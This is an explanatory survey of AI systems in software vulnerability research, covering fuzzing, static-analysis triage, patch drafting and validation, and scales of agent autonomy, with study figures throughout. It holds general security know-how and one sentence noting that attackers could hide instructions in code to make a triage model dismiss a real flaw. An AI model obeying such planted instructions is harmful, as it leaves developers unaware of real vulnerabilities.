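# AI in software vulnerability discovery: from help at single stages to autonomous search

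## What finding a software vulnerability involves

Vulnerability research is the work of finding security flaws in software, showing that they are real and getting them fixed. For decades people did most of it, helped by tools that scan code or run a program on large numbers of test inputs. Since about 2024, AI systems built on large language models have played a growing part. Some help at a single stage of a search that a person or a conventional tool directs. Others are given a program and carry out the whole search without human intervention, which researchers call autonomous or unattended. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), concludes that by November 2026 AI systems had discovered, validated and patched flaws in real software without human intervention.

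### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave wrongly, while a vulnerability is a flaw that somebody can exploit to do harm. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, defines this harm in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) as damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). Under the same rules, even wrong behaviour should not count as a vulnerability if it has no security impact.

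A toy program called Greeter shows the difference between a bug and a vulnerability. It asks for a name and prints a greeting. Its author set aside memory for 20 letters but forgot to check the length of the name before copying it there. A name of 30 letters spills into the neighbouring memory and may crash the program. The missing length check is little more than a bug on a laptop whose only user types their own name, but it is a vulnerability on a public server, where any stranger can crash Greeter for everyone.

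An exploit is a tool or input that uses a vulnerability in an attack. The flaw in Greeter is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers do not know about the missing check. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a specific flaw in one program, from a weakness, which is the general kind of defect behind it. Greeter's vulnerability is an instance of the weakness "copying data without checking its length", which thousands of programs have had.

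Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously tests open-source software. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped fix 50,000 bugs and over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

### The stages and their results

The work starts with choosing a program and ends with checking its repair. Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems on four tasks (discovering a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch) because a reviewer can check the result of each. The entries below for these four tasks follow the group's definitions.

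| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Done correctly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Software that someone might examine | One program, or one part of it | No direct check; only later findings show whether the choice was good |
| Preparing it to run | Source code or a finished program | A working copy under observation | Ordinary inputs behave normally and test inputs reach the code of interest |
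| Discovering a candidate | A codebase, program file or running service | Suspected flaws, each with its location | The maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms a real vulnerability |
| Validating it | A candidate from any source | A verdict and, if the flaw is real, a proof | Real candidates pass and false ones fail |
| Reporting | A validated flaw and its proof | A private report, later a public record | No comparable check; a good report lets the maintainer reproduce the flaw |
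| Patching | A vulnerability and its proof | A fix | The fix removes the root cause and the software still works |
| Validating the patch | A candidate fix | A verdict | Correct fixes pass and wrong ones fail, including wrong ones that pass the tests |

### Choosing and preparing a target

A researcher usually starts with software that many people use and that accepts input from strangers, then narrows the search to the code that handles this input. In Greeter, that is the code that reads the name field. In larger programs the choice is harder, and poor choices leave code untested for years. GitHub's essay *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a case in which two of Ubuntu's default document viewers shipped with a library for an old document format. OSS-Fuzz tested a main component of the viewers but not this library, which contained a critical flaw.

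The researcher then has to run the target somewhere they can watch it. Some programs run on an ordinary computer, but others, such as the software inside a car or a router, need particular hardware, which the researcher has to emulate.

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. To prepare for it, somebody also has to write a fuzz target, a small program that feeds those inputs into the code under test. For Greeter, the fuzz target would turn a string of random bytes into a name and pass it to the greeting function. A bad fuzz target makes the later results unreliable. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this workflow, warns that if the target calls a function in a way the real program never would, the resulting crashes don't indicate real bugs.

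*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) reports that people still write and maintain most of this connecting code by hand, which takes considerable knowledge of the target. The study followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects to see what happens when the tested software changes and the fuzz targets do not. On average the fuzz targets held up surprisingly well, but about 5% lost more than five percentage points of code coverage (the share of the program's code that the test inputs reach) within six months of their last update. Such losses can go unnoticed. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, learned from a 2024 security review that they had accidentally reduced their own coverage drastically.

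### Discovering a candidate

Two kinds of conventional tool do most of the automated searching.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A simple analyser looks for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a copy with no length check. A more elaborate one traces data from an outsider through the program and warns when it reaches a risky operation. Static analysis needs no working build or fuzz target, so developers can use it while still writing the program, and it can examine code that seldom runs in ordinary use.

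Most analysers err on the side of warning, so they raise false alarms. *QASecClaw* (2026), a paper on filtering their output, describes a tool that reports a database attack wherever user input comes near a query, even if the program has already made the input safe. Suppose Greeter cut the name to 20 letters after the first copy, then copied it again for a farewell message. A pattern-matching analyser would flag both copies, although the second is safe. According to *Memoir* (2026), several empirical studies found that false alarms often exceed half of all warnings on real projects, and no existing tool combines wide coverage of vulnerabilities with few false alarms. These tools give up precision (the share of their warnings that are correct) to gain recall (the share of existing flaws that they find).

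Even correct warnings may matter less than they seem to. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 static analysers from papers published through 2024. Together the tools covered 161 kinds of weakness, but most tools focused on a small set of familiar ones, and the vulnerabilities they detected were rarely exploitable.

Fuzzing, by contrast, starts from a few sample inputs. A fuzzer alters them slightly and runs the program on the results, often hundreds or thousands of times a second. Most modern fuzzers use coverage as a guide. *Fuzz testing*, a page in the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes how the fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and builds further inputs from them. Researchers usually add a sanitizer, a set of checks inside the running program that reports memory errors as they happen. In Greeter,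 a name one letter too long may spill into unused memory and cause no visible trouble, but a sanitizer would stop the run at that point.

Fuzzing gives the researcher a list of crashes, each with the input that caused it and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. This is its great advantage over static analysis, because a crash in a well-made fuzz target provides most of the proof that the bug is real.

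But fuzzing finds a flaw only if its inputs reach the flaw and cause a visible failure. The GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. The project had two active fuzzers, which covered around 19% of its code. Even high coverage does not guarantee that a fuzzer will find a flaw. In an example from the same essay, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without a failure, although one particular value would have made the function divide by zero. Fuzzers also mostly miss flaws that need gigabytes of input, or more than a fraction of a second, to appear.

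Flaws that depend on timing are also easy to miss. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that survived continuous fuzzing and several rounds of code review from January 2022 to March 2026. The flaw appeared only when two activities in the same networking code overlapped within a very short window. Until that happened, fuzzers counted no input as progress, and coverage-guided fuzzers spend little effort on code that has stopped producing anything new.

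### Validating: from candidate to proof

A warning or a crash is only a candidate vulnerability. Validating it means deciding whether the flaw is real and, if so, producing a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that demonstrates the flaw. For Greeter, a 30-letter name that reliably crashes the server is enough. A working exploit also counts as proof but is not required.

Before that, the candidates need triage, which means sorting them into real or false, new or duplicate, and serious or trivial. A fuzzer might return several hundred crashes from Greeter, one for each overlong name it tried, all caused by the same missing line. In a real case, *FirmReBugger* (2026), a paper on testing fuzzers for device software, reports that one easily triggered bug had produced about 1,600 crashes in an earlier project's results. The FirmReBugger team went through the crashes again and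 found a second bug, which they believe the first analysts missed because there were so many crashes.

Lbath and colleagues say that triage, proof and repair stayed with human experts, while tools took over much of the searching, because a high share of candidates were false. The work also requires judgements that are hard to write down as rules, such as what the program is for, whether an outsider can reach the faulty line, and whether a strange result is a flaw or a feature. Even a genuine crash may explain little. The crash from the Linux flaw came without a reliable way to reproduce it, and the stack trace did not reveal the cause. People also take part while a fuzzer runs. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a review of 44 papers, divides their role into monitoring, where they watch and interpret the fuzzer's progress, and steering, where they redirect it towards code it has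 not reached. The review lists the cost of that labour among the method's main limits.

### Reporting, records and severity scores

The person who found the flaw in Greeter next reports it to Greeter's maintainer. Under coordinated disclosure, the report stays private for a set period, commonly 90 days, so that the maintainer can release a fix before the details become public.

A flaw that will be made public can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which contains an identifying number, a short description and references. The CVE Program's rules define what counts as one vulnerability, which matters to anyone who counts records to count vulnerabilities. Flaws are counted separately if a developer could fix each one independently. Two unchecked copies in Greeter that need separate repairs should get two numbers. If the faulty copy is in a shared library and ten products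 are vulnerable because they include it, all ten share one number. The organisations that can assign numbers include software makers, open-source projects, researchers and companies that run bug bounty schemes, and the rules leave them a good deal of judgement.

Many records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In its current versions, scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says that the score measures severity, not risk. The basic score describes the flaw itself, so Greeter's would be the same with ten users or ten million. The score also depends on what the scorer knows. If a vendor publishes no details, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, assumes the worst and gives the flaw a 10.0.

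Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add its own severity score to every record. It stopped after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It no longer routinely scores a flaw that the record's issuer has already scored (NIST, 2026), so many newer records have only the issuer's score. NIST now fully analyses only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, that affect US federal government software or that are in critical software, according to SC Media, a security news outlet.

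### Patching and validating the patch

The right fix for Greeter is one line that checks the length of the name before copying it. A wrong fix can look just as good. For example, a patch that rejects only the 30-letter name in the report stops the crash in the proof, but every other long name can still trigger the flaw. A patch that cuts all names to ten letters removes the flaw, but the program then greets Alexandrina as "Alexandrin".

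To check a patch, developers first rerun the proof, then run the program's ordinary tests. Google's *Glossary* for OSS-Fuzz recommends keeping the fuzz target for this purpose, since it can replay the reported crash and catch the flaw if a later change brings it back. A patch must pass these checks, but they aren't sufficient, because the tests may contain no name longer than ten letters and the proof contains only one. Someone still has to confirm that the patch removes the root cause. Human experts also get this wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

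### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It is trained on very large amounts of text, including computer code. Earlier machine-learning detectors mostly labeled a piece of code as vulnerable or not. A language model can also describe the suspected flaw in words, draft a fuzz target or propose a patch. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot later withdraw access.

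An agent is a language model that plans its own steps, uses tools and acts on the results. It might read Greeter's code, identify the copy as a possible flaw, write and run a test with a long name, and try a different length if nothing happens. The model cannot run anything by itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools. The scaffold also controls what the model sees and may divide the work among several agents. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are general-purpose scaffolds.

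Many sources call a scaffold a "harness", but the word has an older meaning in security testing. Lbath and colleagues use it for Claude Code and Codex, while Görz and colleagues use it for the code that connects a fuzzer to a program, meaning one or more fuzz targets. In a statement such as "AI wrote the harness" or "a better harness found more bugs", the word can have either meaning.

Bajaj and colleagues have their agents follow much the same sequence as a human researcher: understand the target, narrow the search, form a hypothesis about a flaw, verify it, then report or patch. The division of work between AI and people can be untidy, even for one flaw. After AI-assisted fuzzing had produced the Linux crash, an agent worked out the cause and wrote a proof in several hours, with many failed attempts and no manual effort. When the team went on to build a working exploit, the agent was stuck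 on one obstacle for two days until a human expert found a way round it. The headline "AI found a vulnerability in Linux" would be fair, but it would leave out which stages the AI did and who did the others.

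## Help at single stages of the search

In stage assistance, a model does one job in a search that a person or a conventional tool directs. It might write a fuzz target, sort real warnings from false ones or draft a patch, and the person or tool then decides what to do with the result. Lbath and colleagues report that in 2024 language models mostly worked at level A2 of their autonomy scale, carrying out individual steps in a process that humans had designed.

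How much a model's output can be trusted depends on how it is checked. A poor fuzz target mostly wastes computer time, because running it soon shows how little code it reaches, but when a model wrongly dismisses a warning, a real flaw stays in the code and may never be noticed.

### Writing fuzz targets

Google began using language models to write fuzz targets for OSS-Fuzz in August 2023 (Google, 2024). The model receives source code from a project and returns a fuzz target for one of the project's functions. The compiler rejects targets that do not build, and a short run of each remaining target shows which parts of the code it reaches. The fuzzer then does the searching, as it would with a target written by a person.

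In November 2024 Google announced that OSS-Fuzz had found 26 new vulnerabilities using fuzz targets written or improved by a model. According to SC Media, the model was Google's code-bison in all 26 cases. Most of the flaws let a program read memory outside the area it had reserved. The most notable was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on for encryption. Google said this flaw had gone unnoticed for 20 years despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Google reported it in September 2024, and OpenSSL's developers fixed it in October.

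The 26 flaws, which Google called a milestone, are few beside the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had already helped to fix in eight years. They are interesting mainly because they were in code that the old fuzz targets had presumably never exercised in a way that made it fail. Google said that nobody could have discovered them without the new targets. People tend to neglect writing fuzz targets, which the model did cheaply. A skilled engineer could probably have written the same ones, but in OpenSSL's case nobody had.

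### A fuzzing lab in less than a day

By June 2026 a model could set up much more than a single fuzz target. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an initiative in which OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a security company, help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws. Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day. The lab covered dozens of entry points (places where outside data enters a program), different builds, several platforms and new sample inputs.

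The engineers set the objectives, launched repeated runs in Codex and refined the prompts. Within those limits the model chose where to extend coverage, which builds and entry points to try, and which candidates were too weak to pursue. Coverage measurements showed it which code the tests had not yet reached.

Trail of Bits estimates that building the same lab by hand would take at least several weeks. This is a rough guide at best, because Trail of Bits built the lab, OpenAI makes the model and published the estimate, and nobody built a second lab by hand for comparison. OpenAI does not report coverage figures for the lab or how many flaws it found.

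The team also used models for other preparatory work. Codex wrote the connecting code for differential testing, which runs several implementations of one protocol on the same inputs and looks for disagreements that may point to bugs. The engineers had candidates to review within days, while such work has usually taken weeks or months. They also built a pipeline that extracts the pattern behind each flaw in old CVE records and searches other code for similar flaws. Other agents then check each candidate twice for false alarms and remove duplicates.

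Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls the output of this kind of search "almost exclusively high-signal", but OpenAI warns that its best models also produce a high volume of false positives. Trail of Bits engineers therefore checked every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

People chose the goals and judged the results throughout, so this work counts as help at single stages. The fuzzing lab is a borderline case because the model planned many of the steps in between.

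### Sorting real warnings from false ones

A human reader would see at once that the second copy in Greeter is safe, although a pattern-matching analyser flags it. Several groups have tested whether a language model can also recognise such false alarms.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built around CodeQL, a widely used analyser. For each warning, the model receives the path that untrusted data takes through the program, the code along that path, and 10 to 20 rules about the type of weakness. It returns a verdict and a confidence level. The pipeline never runs the program, so the only way to check the verdict is to compare it with the judgement of someone who knows the right answer.

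The group tested ten models on 58 warnings from seven real Java projects. Of these, 35 were false alarms and 23 were real flaws. GPT-5 recognised 32 of the false alarms and dismissed none of the real flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dismissed no real flaws, but it recognised only 8 false alarms, so a developer would still have had to read 50 warnings. A small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, recognised 33 false alarms but also dismissed 5 real flaws.

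Gemini 2.5 Pro had been among the best models on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java test programs with known flaws, so success there does not guarantee success on real code. The information supplied with the warning also mattered. GPT-5 had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.955 on the real projects, but only 0.621 when it received just the warning and a few lines of code around each step. Even the higher score may overstate GPT-5's ability, because the flaws have CVE numbers from 2014 to 2023 and their fixes may have been in the models' training data.

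In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, Agrawal and Ahi (2025) report a similarly large reduction in false alarms. They combined the analyser Semgrep with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model they trained further on labelled examples. Across 25 open-source repositories, Semgrep alone produced 350 warnings, of which 225 were false. The combined system produced 190 findings, of which 20 were false, so precision rose from 35.7% to 89.5%.

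Their claim of 100% recall is much weaker. They measured recall against a list of 170 known flaws, and the system's correct findings also number 170, so the list contains nothing that the system missed. In 250,000 lines of real code, it is more likely that the list is incomplete than that the system found every flaw.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested agents, which can open further files before they reach a verdict. Four analysers together wrongly flagged 98.3% of the safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark. An agent that combined Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent scaffold cut this to 6.3%, while the same model cut it only to 23.0% when it had to reach a verdict in a single pass. The agent did better partly because it checked other files. In one case, a program seemed to build a file name from a user's input, but the agent opened a helper file and found that the "input" was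 always the same harmless word.

However, the agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22.25%. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker tamper with database queries, but 84.5% of those that involved weak hashing (an unsafe method of computing a fingerprint for data). The agent was good at tracing data through a program. But judging whether a hashing method is strong enough takes outside knowledge, and the agent often treated warnings about weak hashing as mere advice on good practice.

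Not every model did better as an agent. DeepSeek Chat left 13.1% of the safe programs flagged when it worked as an agent, compared with 11.2% in a single pass. Xiong and Zhang read the cases where the agent had done worse and found that it had shifted from checking the warning to looking for any possible flaw in the program.

To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also tested 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects whose developers had fixed the flaws in early 2026, after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. The agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 correct warnings. In a single pass, the model recognised only 8 of the false alarms, and giving it every file that the agent had opened did not raise that number. The gain therefore seems to come from following up one question after another. However, the sample is small, and some of the warnings concerned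 matters such as unused code, which an attacker could seldom exploit.

The table compares the studies. Some of its percentages follow from counts and rates that the researchers published.

| Study and model | Warnings from | False alarms left, as a share of the original number | Correct warnings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, GPT-5 | Seven Java projects | 9% | 0% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seven Java projects | 77% | 0% |
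| Iranmanesh and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Seven Java projects | 6% | 22% |
| Agrawal and Ahi, Llama 3 8B | 25 repositories | 9% | Unknown |
| Xiong and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | OWASP Benchmark | 6% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, GPT-5 agent | Real Java projects | 7% | 67% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | Five C and C++ projects | 5% | 4% |

A model that sorts an analyser's warnings recovers much of the lost precision but often loses recall, by amounts that vary widely. GPT-5 dismissed no real flaws in one study and two thirds of them in another, which used a different scaffold and different warnings. Xiong and Zhang conclude that agents should advise the people who read the warnings and should not dismiss any automatically. Agrawal and Ahi also caution that an attacker could hide an instruction in the code that leads the model to dismiss a real flaw.

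### Drafting patches

Meta (2025) credits Google with the first attempt to use a language model to fix crashes found by fuzzing. The model fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's collection. In March 2024, GitHub introduced Copilot Autofix, which drafts fixes for CodeQL warnings. A developer decides whether to use each fix.

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) question whether the proof and the program's existing tests are enough to check such a draft patch. When human developers fix a vulnerability, they often also write new tests, which contain extra information, such as where the root cause lies. A patch that passes the old tests might fail the new ones.

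A patch can also introduce new flaws. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) compared patches for more than 20,000 software issues, most of them unrelated to security. Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

A study of newer models by the password-manager company 1Password is more detailed but more disputed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (short for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects"), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities that had become public between March and May 2026. They picked ones whose official fixes changed several parts of the code. They varied how the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration,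 and what information they gave the models, some of which was wrong. This produced 6,480 patches. They left out 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of the patches removed the vulnerability without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% removed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The Greeter patch that cuts every name to ten letters would belong in this group. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

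More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile. They blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place, where another input might still reach it. 1Password counts 17% of all the patches as robust fixes. Wrong guidance about the cause or the remedy lowered the share of clean fixes to 15%, and correct guidance raised it only to 31%.

These figures are less solid than they look, because each of the two models graded its own patches as well as the other's. Mierczuk and colleagues then averaged the grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points to passages in the paper that show how unreliable this grading was. The automated grades matched the researchers' own reading only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches repeated a mistake in the maintainers' first official fix, and the graders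 caught it in only 24.

The blog post calls the 26.0% figure false, but the grading errors it describes mostly made bad patches look good, so the true share of clean fixes could well be lower. Its stronger complaint is that the study did not measure how often skilled developers fix such flaws correctly at the first attempt. The Linux maintainers evidently failed to do so. The effect of good guidance is also uncertain, since flyingpenguin reports a 65.0% success rate with correct guidance and 1Password reports 31%. 1Password, which revised the paper in October 2026, accepts that the study's default settings and cost limits may have held the models back.

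Models do far better on PatchEval-Verified, a benchmark of real past vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of them, and that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. Both tests included GPT-5.5, so the choice of model cannot explain much of the gap. The 1Password team chose new flaws with complicated fixes, sometimes misled the models, and rejected any patch that changed anything else. Models also do well when the task is narrow. By mid-2025, Mystique, a system that carries an existing fix over to other code, was producing patches that worked about as often as an expert's.

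### Judging patches

If models can draft patches faster than people can read them, another model could judge the patches instead. Lbath and colleagues report that, on a benchmark the security company Mobb published in June 2026, a model acting as judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

Whether 85% accuracy is good enough depends on how many of the patches are bad. Suppose the judge is wrong 15% of the time about good and bad patches alike. If 80 out of 100 patches are correct, the judge accepts 68 of those and 3 of the bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted patches are defective. If only 26 are correct, as in the 1Password study, it accepts about 22 correct patches and 11 bad ones, so a third of the accepted patches are defective.

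Difficult patches may also be harder to judge. The 65.9% agreement in the 1Password study is well below Mobb's 85%, although the two teams used different patches and grading schemes. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for automatic patch validation as weak. In comments 1Password published with its results, Anthropic recommends running the software to check patches instead of only inspecting the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

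### Effects on human researchers

Neither the studies of warnings and patches nor Trail of Bits ran a controlled study of whether people find more flaws, or find them sooner, with a model's help. Such a study would give researchers of similar skill the same targets, let a randomly chosen half use a model, and compare the flaws found and the hours spent.

The available figures on time saved come mostly from people with a stake in the tools. GitHub advertised in August 2024 that Copilot Autofix let developers secure code more than three times faster. Agrawal and Ahi report that analysts using their system took 91% less time on average to confirm a finding, but in describing the experiment they do not say how many analysts took part or who used which tool. Trail of Bits compared its day of work on the fuzzing lab with its own estimate of several weeks.

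The differences are large enough that AI probably saves some time, at least on routine preparation. But each figure covers a single stage, and working faster at one stage can create more work at the next. The fuzzing lab took less than a day to build, but that time doesn't include the work people still had to do to reproduce each candidate flaw, check it against the project's documentation and reassess its severity.

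## What autonomy means and how systems are classified

Some systems, such as Trail of Bits' fuzzing lab, fall between helping with single stages and searching unattended. Several groups have proposed scales for classifying such systems. The same system often ranks differently on different scales, mainly because the groups mean different things by "autonomous".

### Automation, autonomy and capability

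An automated system carries out steps that somebody fixed in advance, while an autonomous system chooses its own steps and changes them when something unexpected happens. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes this distinction from robotics. An assembly-line robot that makes the same weld thousands of times without help is automated but not autonomous. The same is true of an old-style web scanner, which visits every page of a site and flags whatever matches a list of known signatures. An AI agent can decide which parts of the site seem promising, write a test for them and interpret the outcome.

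By this definition, running unattended does not make a system autonomous. A fuzzer can run on Greeter for a month without supervision, but it repeats one fixed loop. The line is not sharp, since a fuzzer that keeps its most useful inputs is adapting slightly. Unattended systems also predate language models. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines competed to find and patch flaws without human help.

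*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator, but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, has little agency but high autonomy. Mayoral-Vilches would probably call this agent automated rather than autonomous.

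Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well a system does the job. An agent that searches Greeter all night by itself and delivers 100 reports, 99 of them false, is autonomous but bad at the job. Another agent might ask a person's permission before every command, yet find the missing length check within minutes and raise no false alarms. Removing the permission step would make this second agent more autonomous but no better at finding flaws. For this reason, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows Feng and colleagues in treating capability benchmarks as insufficient for measuring autonomy.

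### The driving levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is the one for cars published by the standards organisation SAE International.

At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to watch constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one part of a city. A Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

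These levels describe how the car and driver divide the work, not how well the car drives. A car's level depends on its design, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if it happens to cross a country without the driver touching the wheel.

### Scales based on the work left to people

Lbath and colleagues keep the driving scale's central idea of defining each level by what a person still has to do. They rate discovery, validation, patching and patch validation separately, so a system can have a high level for finding flaws and a low one for fixing them.

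| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Specifies those steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Prepares each target, or helps when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Chooses the target, then stays out of the run |
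| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing |

Help at single stages corresponds to A1 and A2, and unattended search begins at A4. The fuzzing lab probably belongs at A3, because the engineers kept launching new runs and refining the prompts.

The step from A3 to A4 closely matches the step from Level 3 to Level 4 in driving, where the driver no longer has to be ready to take over. The top levels differ because a Level 5 car could go anywhere, while an A5 agent could in principle be limited to searching one kind of software, as long as it chooses its own work.

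The driving levels don't measure quality, so Lbath and colleagues add a scale for correctness. They base it on precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. They separately record recall and the share of targets for which a system delivered any result, when sources report either figure.

| Category | How often the delivered results hold up |
|---|---|
| C0, below the bar | Most do not |
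| C1, capable | Most do, but each is still worth checking |
| C2, expert | As often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate exists |
| C3, audited code | As often as an expert's, in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |

Each result also has an access tier and an evidence grade. The access tier is T1 for systems available only inside the organisation that built them, T2 for those available to selected partners or to customers who buy through a sales contact, T3 for those available to anyone who signs up, and T4 for open-weight models. The tier covers the scaffold as well as the model, so a private scaffold around a public model does not count as public. The evidence grade is E1 if only the developer reports the result, E2 if the report includes details that others can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed it.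 C3 requires at least E2. A result of A4·C2 at T4 with grade E2 means that an open-weight system worked on its own to search the targets it was given, was correct about as often as an expert, and was reported with details that others can check.

A system receives an autonomy level only if its results reach C1. The agent that delivered 99 false reports out of 100 would not reach A4, although it worked entirely alone. Without this rule, a program that printed random line numbers could qualify as A4. But the rule also means that an A-level partly reflects the quality of a system's results, not just its independence.

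Feng and colleagues also order their levels by what is left to the user. Their scale covers all kinds of agents and has no level zero.

| Level | The user's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences |
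| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked, needs a password or wants a consequential action approved |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The user in this scale can be another AI agent, and scaffolds for vulnerability research often divide a search among several agents. A patch-writing agent that waits for instructions from a coordinating agent is at L1, even if no person is monitoring the system. A group of agents that are each at a low level can therefore carry out a search unattended.

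The same level number can mean different things on different scales, so calling a product "a level 3 agent" means little without naming the scale. *Defining AI Agents* also describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. Those words describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues apply them to the user, in the opposite order.

### Scales based on what the system does

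Mayoral-Vilches assigns each system a single overall level based on which of four functions it performs: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them and mitigating them.

| Level | Name | Functions the system performs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | None | Impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual | None; a person uses conventional tools | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Planning | PentestGPT |
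| 3 | Semi-automated | Planning, scanning, exploiting | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | All four, with human oversight | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | All four, in all conditions, without people | None |

This scale follows the driving levels most closely. Mayoral-Vilches compares Level 1 tools to adaptive cruise control and Level 3 systems to a car that can drive itself on a motorway while its driver stays ready to take over.

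However, the range of functions and the degree of independence do not always increase together. An agent that searches code unattended for a month but never fixes anything stays at Level 3, because it lacks mitigation. Lbath and colleagues would give the same agent A4 for discovery and A0 for patching, which is more informative. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same functions and differ only in human oversight. The only example at Level 4 is CAI, an open-source framework from Mayoral-Vilches's own team, which he says aims for that level and is "semi-autonomous" in practice.

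CLASP, the framework in *Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), uses a scale of 1 to 5 to score how deeply a system works at each stage of security work. Its levels leave out the human role and keep little more than the numbered steps of the driving levels.

| Stage | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Lists the target's parts | Ranks the most likely and serious lines of attack |
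| Exploitation | Notes a plausible flaw without triggering it | Gains control beyond the application itself |
| Root cause analysis | Describes the symptoms | Identifies the general weakness behind the flaw |
| Patching | Produces a patch that does not compile or apply | Produces a small, maintainable patch that breaks nothing |
| Validating the patch | Checks that the program still runs | Checks for the whole class of similar flaws |

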